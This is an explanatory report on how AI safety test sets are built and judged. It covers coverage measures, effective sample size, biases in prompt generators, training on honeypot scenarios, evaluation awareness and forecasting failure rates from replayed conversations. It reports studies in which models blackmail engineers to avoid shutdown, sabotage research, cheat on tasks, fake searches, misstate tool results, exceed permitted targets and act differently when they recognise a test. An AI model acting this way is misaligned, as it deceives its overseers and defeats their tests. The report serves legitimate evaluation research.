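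fⱼ = vⱼ · (h − μ)

where h is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average over the 100 calibration prompts, and vⱼ is the direction. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

RACC combines six criteria. Three of them look at features separately:

- the share of features that at least one prompt pushes above a threshold
- the share that rank among the two strongest for at least one prompt
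- the share of each feature's ten intensity levels that the prompts reach

The other three measure combinations. The first counts how many of the 2,016 possible pairs of features occur together in a prompt. For the second and third, software sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters. The second counts the clusters that the test prompts fall into, and the third counts the clusters that have a test prompt unusually far from their centre.

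Wei and colleagues started with a base set of harmful prompts and added the same number of new prompts of one kind or another. The table gives the average rise in coverage for three small open models, with prompts from the public test sets SorryBench and ORBench.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron counts, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron counts, ORBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
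| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Rephrasings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Other harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Prompts known to cause failures | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

RACC puts the four kinds in the right order on both test sets, while the neuron counts rise most for the harmless prompts. RACC only partly meets the requirement about rephrasings, because on ORBench rephrasings raised its score by 6.7%, more than half as much as other harmful prompts did.

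The measure seems most useful for deciding which prompts to keep. Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts with an equal number of rephrasings and harmless ones, then picked batches by how much each added to coverage. After they picked half the batches from the SorryBench pool, 70% of the prompts chosen with RACC were useful, compared with 25% of those chosen with neuron counts. Choosing at random would have given about 50%.

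RACC still depends on a list of 100 calibration prompts that someone made. In one experiment, each calibration set covered two categories of harm. Test sets about two other categories scored 25% lower on average than test sets about the same two. A low score may therefore mean that a test set is narrow, or only that its subject was missing from the calibration set.

The medicine test is also difficult because RACC should ignore harmless prompts. "I feel better, so I've stopped my tablets" is harmless to type, even though the reply could be dangerous. A measure built from harmful requests could easily give such a message almost no credit. Outside testers also can't use RACC on most commercial models, because they can't see the hidden states. Wei and colleagues tested it on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

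### Why 4,800 prompts can be worth 378

A test set can cover everything on a list and still contain much less information than its size suggests. The 4,800 medicine prompts fall into 120 groups, one for each pairing of a medicine with a reason for stopping. The 40 prompts in a group differ only in the speaker and the phrasing. If the target model handles one badly, it will probably handle many of the others badly too.

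The effective sample size of a test set is the number of independent prompts that would give as much information as the whole set. Let n be the total number of prompts, m the number in each group, and r the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same group. When r is 0, one result doesn't help predict another in the same group, and when r is 1, all the prompts in a group pass or fail together.

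Suppose that each result has variance σ², the usual measure of how much it varies. The average of m independent results would have variance σ²/m. But each group also contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different prompts, and each pair adds a covariance of rσ². The variance of a group's average is therefore

(mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²) ÷ m² = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

There are n/m groups. If they are independent of one another, averaging over them divides the variance by n/m, which gives (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r). A set of independent prompts would need to have this size to give the same variance:

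effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, the medicine test has an effective sample size of 4,800 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 4,800 ÷ 12.7, or about 378. If the model fails on 10% of the prompts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.85 if all 4,800 prompts are treated as independent. Even 378 is probably too high, because the formula treats the groups as independent, but ten of them concern each medicine.

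Writing more phrasings would hardly help. Doubling every group to 80 prompts would bring the total to 9,600 but raise the effective sample size only from 378 to 389, and no number of added phrasings could raise it above 120 ÷ 0.3 = 400. Keeping 4,800 prompts but spreading them over 240 groups of 20 would raise it to about 716. The team would therefore gain more by adding medicines and reasons than by adding speakers.

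The similarity helps when comparing matched prompts, because the correlation within each pair makes a difference easier to detect. The same set can therefore be useful for these comparisons even if it gives a poor estimate of an overall rate.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a correlation of about 0.74 between school maths problems made from the same template, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project. The medicine test would be equivalent to about 161 independent prompts at the first correlation and about 1,875 at the second. Safety prompts made from templates may be closer to the maths problems, since both change details within a fixed sentence, but a team should measure the correlation in a pilot run.

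Qiu also checked the formula against real results. Scores on 100 maths problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one random draw to another. Scores on 100 problems from only 10 templates varied by 9.2 points, close to the 9.4 the formula predicted. In the ten-template design, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 54% of the time. Widening them with a correlation estimated from 15 other questions raised this to at least 93%.

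*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a more extreme case. It tests advice on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation among questions from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91. The effective sample size was about 130, although the figures imply roughly 5,200 questions. For a model that answers 75% correctly, accounting for the correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

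The correction matters just as much when a test finds no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly such a result should change someone's opinion of a model. That strength is proportional to the number of approximately independent prompts, so entering 4,800 instead of 378 would overstate it by a factor of nearly 13.

### Choosing how many scenarios are distinct

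Some generators let testers control the grouping. In Anthropic's tool Bloom, the diversity setting is the share of tests that come from distinct scenarios. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a tester requests 50 tests at a setting of 0.2, and the generator creates 10 scenarios and four altered versions of each, which makes 10 groups of five. With r = 0.3, those 50 tests give about as much information as 23 independent ones. At a setting of 1, all 50 scenarios are distinct, though they may still share themes that the generator produces often.

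Gupta and colleagues generated six test sets with different diversity settings and asked a language model to rate the variety of each without telling it the setting. Its ratings followed the settings closely, so the setting does change how varied the tests are. Low diversity is useful for checking whether small details matter. Scores for altered versions of a scenario varied in much the same pattern as scores for exact repeats.

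A newer version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, has separate settings for the number of scenarios and the number of variations on each. A variation might change the user's name or make the request more emotional. Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, counting the originals. Reporting "15 tests from 5 scenarios" gives readers a much better idea of the evidence than "15 tests" alone.

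People can also guide a generator while they work. In Lee and Kahng's *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2026), 16 people recruited through South Korean university mailing lists wrote instructions for a model that moderates online comments. Each had ten minutes for a task with a generator that suggested difficult test comments, and ten minutes for another in which they had to think of the comments themselves. With the generator, 93 of 179 tests (52%) exposed a failure, compared with 23 of 86 (27%) without it. Tests made with the generator also covered an average of 58% of a list of 24 categories, compared with 49% for those made without it.

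The generator clearly helped these people find failures, but the two percentages exaggerate how much more they learned. Whenever someone explained a failure, the tool could write three similar comments to check whether it happened again. One discovery could therefore become four failures, and the 93 failures probably include far fewer independent ones. The wider coverage came from test sets about twice the size, as Lee and Kahng acknowledge, and one participant complained that comments generated together seemed alike. The study is also too limited to show how much a generator would help a professional safety team, since it had only 16 people, short sessions and one kind of task.

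### Situations on nobody's list

All these measures compare a test set with an existing reference, whether a list of categories, a policy, other test sets or a calibration set. Using several reference sets may still leave gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted HarmBench and two test sets for agents into one grid of attack types. The three sets had no cells in common, and many cells were empty. Three more sets, including AdvBench, filled none of the empty cells. A new test set could therefore match all six and leave the same cells empty. The grid is also limited to the attack types its designers thought of.

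Suppose a user with diabetes asks a chatbot for help packing for a three-week trek and says they are leaving behind anything that needs a fridge. A good answer would ask about their insulin. The medicine team's list of reasons for stopping doesn't include this one, and the user never mentions stopping. The team's category coverage would be 100% even without this conversation. If the team added it, the embedding method might count it as novel, but it would do the same for a question about repairing a tractor. RACC might give it little credit because the request looks harmless. The team can't count this case as missing until someone thinks of it or finds it in a real conversation.

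## When a test set reflects its generator

When a language model writes the messages in a test about medicine, the results partly reflect the model that wrote them. Testers often call this overfitting, a statistical term for fitting one set of data so closely that the fit fails on new data, but they use the word for three different problems. The generator may write some kinds of message far more often than others. The developer may have trained the target model on prompts like those in the test. Or the target model may recognise the test as artificial and respond differently. New prompts from the same generator can expose a model that has memorised the old ones, but they will repeat the generator's habits and look just as artificial.

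### The generator's habits

The model failed on 5% of the template prompts about cost and 15% of those about feeling better. If 80% of a generator's prompts are about cost and 20% are about feeling better, the measured failure rate is 7%. If those proportions are reversed, the rate is 13%.

Gupta and colleagues looked for such habits in Bloom, which lets testers choose a different model for each stage. They used four models to generate 100 questions each for a test of political bias, repeated this three times, and used another model to classify the questions. Grok 4 produced many more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the other models did. Kimi K2 produced more with a conservative slant, and nearly all of GPT-5's were neutral. Most questions from Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were requests for opinions, while most from GPT-5 and Kimi K2 were about policy. A team that used only GPT-5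 could easily miss a bias that appears when users write in charged language.

The other settings also affected the questions. Two charged examples in the seed, one from each side, made the questions more charged in both directions. When the researchers gave the generator web search and pointed it to the two main US parties' websites, it wrote mostly neutral questions about policy. Turning off its extended reasoning produced an almost even spread of questions from left to right. The researchers classified only the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a target model's bias score would have changed.

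A second experiment did measure the effect on scores. It used three of the planted traits from Bloom's validation, including "increasing pep", in which a model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The experiment compared four models for running the conversations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each trait and did all the grading. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the altered model scored about 1 point higher for pep than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points higher when the other three models ran them. A team that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely there, although the altered model had explicit instructions to show it.

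Gupta and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5 did so badly. It seemed to them the best at simulating complicated technical settings such as coding, so it isn't a poor choice for every test. Opus 4.1 was the best at bringing out the planted traits, but it had also written the scenarios and graded the results, which may have given it an advantage.

Bloom's rankings of models change more when some settings are varied than others. The researchers ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when judging, then measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means identical. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversations, but 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning Bloom's own models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased almost every time, while the other three changed places. With only four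 models, an agreement of 0.38 could easily be due to chance.

### How much language models repeat themselves

Using several generators helps only if their outputs differ. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. Each model tended to repeat itself, and different models often produced very similar answers, sometimes sharing long passages.

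In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the original study's examples with 15 newer models. Each model wrote 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The researchers still consider the original evidence weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had counted two answers as converging if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold, because answers to the same request share a subject and a style. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

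Neither study has a reliable set of human answers for comparison, so it isn't clear that models are more repetitive than people. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Even if models are no more repetitive than people, a team that asks for 1,000 messages and gets 800 about side effects has a lopsided test.

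Asking for originality doesn't clearly solve this. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one estimate of the number of directions in which the answers' embeddings varied rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas, which gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and chance could explain that difference. This count is uncertain because the model that did the labelling couldn't classify about four in ten of the reworded answers. Still, an instruction to "be creative" could produce a hundred vivid characters who nearly all want to stop their tablets for the same reason. Counting the reasons would reveal this repetition, which measuring the distance between prompts could miss.

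A generator can also copy patterns from its examples. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that widely used safety datasets overuse openly alarming words and contain many near-duplicates. A generator that imitates such examples may write about "dangerously abandoning my medication", when a real patient would more likely write "can I skip these".

The obvious remedy is to give the same description to several generators and report a failure rate for each. Suppose four generators write 1,000 messages each, and the target model fails on 4%, 5%, 5% and 12% of them. The average is 6.5%, but that isn't necessarily a better estimate of the rate in real use, because users don't write like an equal mix of four language models. The 12% rate is more useful because those 120 failures are worth reading. They may reveal a kind of message that the other generators seldom wrote, or a fault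 in the fourth generator's prompts.

Several generators can still share a gap. Gupta and colleagues sorted their political questions into opinion, policy and cultural questions. None of the four models wrote many cultural questions under any of the settings, so combining their output would still have produced very few. Testers have to notice such a gap themselves and ask for the missing questions.

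### Training on prompts like the test

When a developer finds a failure with generated prompts, the quickest fix is to generate thousands more of the same kind and train the model to handle them well. The test score then improves, even if the training data contains no prompts from the test. The similarity between training and test prompts is harder to spot than a published test that has leaked into the training data, because a search for copied prompts will find nothing.

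*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested models in fictional workplaces, where they had a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Testers call a scenario with such a planted opportunity a honeypot. The researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of new honeypots and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that didn't take the unethical option. They also tried a different kind of training data, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Then they measured the average failure rate on three honeypot tests, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

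| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Failure rate on the honeypot tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

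Training on honeypots similar to these tests removed about 95% of the misbehaviour the tests measured. But it did not improve results on a separate automated assessment that covered a broader range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

The advice data matched the best honeypot result with about 1/28 as much text, and the model trained on it also did better on the separate assessment. But the two kinds of data differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance to the test or show that training data should resemble it as little as possible. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to follow Anthropic's written principles, and when the researchers left out this step, the failure rate was 19%, so the quality of the responses clearly mattered a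 great deal.

The released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had some training on these honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the experiments.

Improvements can carry over to other tests. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across varied tests, o3 then withheld or distorted relevant information 0.4% of the time, down from 13%, and o4-mini did so 0.3% of the time, down from 8.7%. OpenAI warns that part of the drop may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. But it reported in July 2026 that when a model improved on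 tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in production.

To find out whether a gain carries over to prompts unlike those in training, a team needs a held-out test, which the people training the model don't use. Using a generator that wrote none of the training prompts helps, but if it works from the same description and examples, it may write more honeypots in fictional offices. The format and the situations should differ too. For a chatbot trained on single messages about stopping a medicine, the held-out test could use long conversations about household budgets in which a prescription is one of the bills. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 1% on the single messages but only to 9% on the conversations, most of the improvement applies only to messages like those in training.

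Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score has started to fit the model to the test, even though none of the test's prompts were in the training data.

A model cannot have memorised prompts written after its training finished. But if the team uses the same generator and seed, the new prompts will closely resemble the ones used in training, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations. A test with a new design is more informative. OpenAI built one after an incident involving Hugging Face, to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

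How much the 0% failure rate shows depends on whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on similar tasks. OpenAI later updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, to clarify which tests it had built after training and how its honeypot test was related to the training. In the update, OpenAI also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Any developer that reports a very low failure rate on generated prompts should disclose the same information.

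### Recognising a test

Training on generated tests may also teach a model what a test looks like, a risk Gupta and colleagues raise about Bloom. Models are already good at telling tests from real use. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses in real conversations, in replayed ones (where the model writes a new reply to a real conversation) and in conventional tests. They gave each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also used a model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model.

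| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for hidden misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

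Two of OpenAI's private tests were almost as easy to recognise, at 98.9% and 99.5%, so the model didn't need to have seen a test before to recognise it. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

These figures don't prove that GPT-5.2 behaves differently in tests. The detector was asked directly whether a finished transcript came from a test, whereas the model taking the test was working on a task and may never have considered the question. A model can also recognise a test without having any reason to change its answer. Nearly every AIME transcript was recognisable as a test, but knowing that a maths problem comes from a test doesn't make it easier to solve. If a model did change its behaviour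 whenever the detector would have flagged a test, it would also do so in about one real conversation in twenty.

A model can also recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A team that counted only these mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

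### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct way to test whether a model's beliefs about its situation affect its behaviour is to change those beliefs and leave everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment of this kind with a honeypot that tempted models to cheat on a task. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one scenario. It also measures the effect of telling a model that it is being tested, which may differ from the effect when a model works this out for itself.

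According to a Claude system card quoted by Ivanov, Anthropic researchers tried to change the model's belief that it was being tested by suppressing a pattern in its internal activity associated with being in a test. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more often. Suppressing other patterns linked to test awareness, or random ones, had much smaller effects. This suggests that test awareness made the model look somewhat safer than it was, although the suppressed pattern may also represent something other than a belief about tests.

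Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

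The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers didn't assign these guesses at random, however, so a clearer warning could have made it easier both to guess the purpose and to do the right thing. The test and real cases were also only roughly matched. Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

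Late 2026 models show more signs of test awareness than their predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures that Anthropic published in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. A grader using tools that read the model's internal activity judged that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of the audit conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse. Without that information, nobody can tell whether to adjust the measured failure rate up or down.

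OpenAI's models show a similar trend. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses at high reasoning effort. The November system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The 41.1% and Anthropic's 43% come from different tests and definitions, so they don't show which company's models are more aware.

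### Making the tests more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is designed to make simulated conversations harder to recognise. At each turn, a second model checks the auditor's work before it reaches the target model, and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenario instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied nobody was watching, and moving many of the opportunities to misbehave to later in the conversation.

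Some clues are unavoidable. A test of whether a chatbot leaks private records has to give it private records, even if few real chatbots have such access. The check therefore focuses on avoidable clues, such as tool results that contradict each other or users who behave oddly. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, and the check sometimes flags something it shouldn't or misses an avoidable clue.

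Anthropic tried both measures on ten target models. Among the Claude models, the median drop in awareness was 47.3% with both measures, 37.2% with the check alone and 21.7% with the revised instructions alone. These are relative drops, so a model that had mentioned a test in 40 of 100 conversations would still do so in about 21 with both measures. Anthropic had refined the measures using models' statements about being tested, and it doesn't have firm evidence of how much the measures reduce unstated awareness.

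For most models, the rate of misbehaviour stayed about the same even though awareness of being tested fell. Perhaps the lost awareness hadn't been affecting their behaviour much, or perhaps they still recognised the tests without mentioning it. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the conversations, it found that some models had missed the opportunities, which were now less obvious and surrounded by routine material, so the drop probably doesn't mean the models had become safer.

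Testers should record whether the target model noticed an opportunity to misbehave. If a model misbehaves in 6 of 100 conversations but noticed the opportunity in only 60, its failure rate is 6% of all conversations and 10% of those in which it had a real choice. An older version of the test with more obvious opportunities might have produced a rate closer to 10%.

Some teams discard conversations in which the model seems to recognise the test. When Gupta and colleagues filtered 150 conversations about self-preference this way, also removing unrealistic or invalid ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate rose slightly. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, or the discarded conversations may have been bad tests that wouldn't have produced the failure anyway.

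Test settings need constant updating to stay realistic because more capable models detect smaller inconsistencies. OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as a test. Replayed conversations have the same weakness when a model has to invent tool results.

### Checking against questions that people wrote

A small set of human-written prompts can reveal problems that several generators share. For the medicine test, a pharmacist could write 200 messages without seeing the generated ones. Suppose the target model fails on 5% of 4,000 varied generated messages and on 24 of the pharmacist's 200, or 12%. The margin of error on the 12% is about 4.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The team could then read the 24 failures to see what the generators had left out. If the model failed on only 7% of the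 pharmacist's messages, 200 would be too few to tell whether the two sets really differed.

The pharmacist's set would have its own patterns, just as the human-written questions in the 2022 collection covered a narrow range of topics. It also wouldn't necessarily be harder to recognise as a test. People write the AIME's questions, and the detector still identified nearly all of those transcripts as tests. Someone writing a test message tends to name the drug, state the problem and end with a clear question. The team might do better to ask the pharmacist to write down what patients have said at the counter, with identifying details removed.

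## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates

A company that runs a chatbot can learn from its logs how often people send each kind of message, which it couldn't learn from another source of realistic messages, such as a pharmacist's notes. OpenAI uses its logs in deployment simulation, a method it published in June 2026. It takes conversations users had with an older model, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and uses the share of bad replies to predict the failure rate after release.

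### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose a user told GPT-5.2 that their blood pressure tablets made them dizzy, read its answer, and wrote back, "So I'll just stop tonight." OpenAI's software removes account details and other identifying information, then picks user messages at random. If it picks this user's second message, it keeps that message and everything before it, including GPT-5.2's first answer, and deletes the rest. The new model then writes a reply.

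An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Researchers add any important ones to the list, write grading instructions for each category, and then keep those instructions fixed. A language model grades the replies, and the failure rate in each category becomes the forecast. After the release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model. If the researchers made the instructions stricter in between, the model could look worse than the forecast because of the grading.

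Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. None of the 20 is bad medical advice, so the medicine team would have to write its own grading instructions, but it could apply them to the same replies.

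The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real failure rates. The model was already out by then, so OpenAI couldn't have used the revised forecasts to decide whether to release it.

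### Predicting which failures will become more common

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with the difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for its safety reports. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in harmful content, while the difficult prompts predicted seven. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the replay result as 92% accuracy. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts, and of those, replay got all four right and the difficult prompts got two.

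Replay was right in five cases where the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. But three of those five cases concern extremism. None of the four models failed on the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts couldn't predict whether the failure rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The ties still show a weakness of fixed test sets. Extremist content became more than five times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and a test set that every model passes can't detect such an increase.

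The difficult prompts also came from real users, so the comparison is between a random sample of real prompts and a hand-picked one. Williams and colleagues regard the difficult prompts as a strong example of conventional testing, which seems fair, but they didn't compare replay with prompts generated from templates or by language models.

To compare the two methods on exact rates, the researchers had to convert scores on the difficult prompts into forecasts. For each category, they fitted a line (on logarithmic scales) to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent crime, for example, so the line gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0. Replay was more accurate in six of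 nine categories. Its average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this as a confirmed prediction.

Replay could also have revealed a new misbehaviour before GPT-5.1 was released, without anyone having to think of a test for it. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. When the researchers later ran their audit on replayed GPT-5.1 conversations, it found this behaviour. However, this is a single example and a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would find something subtler.

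### Predicting how often they will happen

The researchers measure the error of a forecast as the larger rate divided by the smaller one. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI reports that this was the median error across the three releases. Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast that repeated last year's rates would probably have a high correlation too, because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others whichever model people use.

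The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
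| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. A developer relying on the old rate would have missed this increase. But replay predicted a large fall in calculator hacking when the rate actually more than tripled, so its forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It also missed a roughly 2.5-fold rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, which can harm vulnerable users.

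The researchers had predicted that replay would beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that every rate stays where it was for the previous model. It didn't. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If p is the forecast rate and q is the real one, the score per response is

score = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

and a lower score is better. Replay had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast (p = 0.66).

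Three categories account for nearly all of that difference. Replay did much worse than the no-change forecast on invented facts and calculator hacking and much better on tool results, while the differences in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out. The score gives common failures more weight, so a large relative error on a rare one such as extremism hardly affects it. A typing mistake in the April registration also affected the result. It listed GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Replay was ahead on average, though not significantly, until correcting the number put it behind.

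A forecast of no change is hard to beat when the real rate changes little. Replay had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer can't use this to decide when to trust replay, because the developer learns which rates changed only after the release.

### Separating the sources of error

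To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Since the model and the prompts were the same as in real use, any gap beyond random variation had to come from the replay environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. The actual forecast used the same environment but GPT-5.2's conversations, so the gap between the two replays shows the effect of using older prompts. The two gaps multiply:

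real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations ÷ forecast)

Suppose the real rate is 30, replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, and the forecast from older prompts was 12. The replay environment lowers the rate by a factor of 3 and the older prompts raise it by a factor of 1.2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT's users get, and they say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will type. But the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was small for users. After a larger change, such as a pharmacy's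 chatbot gaining the power to cancel prescriptions, the old conversations would contain few if any requests to cancel one.

Replaying newer conversations would probably make the forecast more accurate. In the typical category, a model's failure rate varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The forecast used GPT-5.2 conversations up to January 2026, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 12 March.

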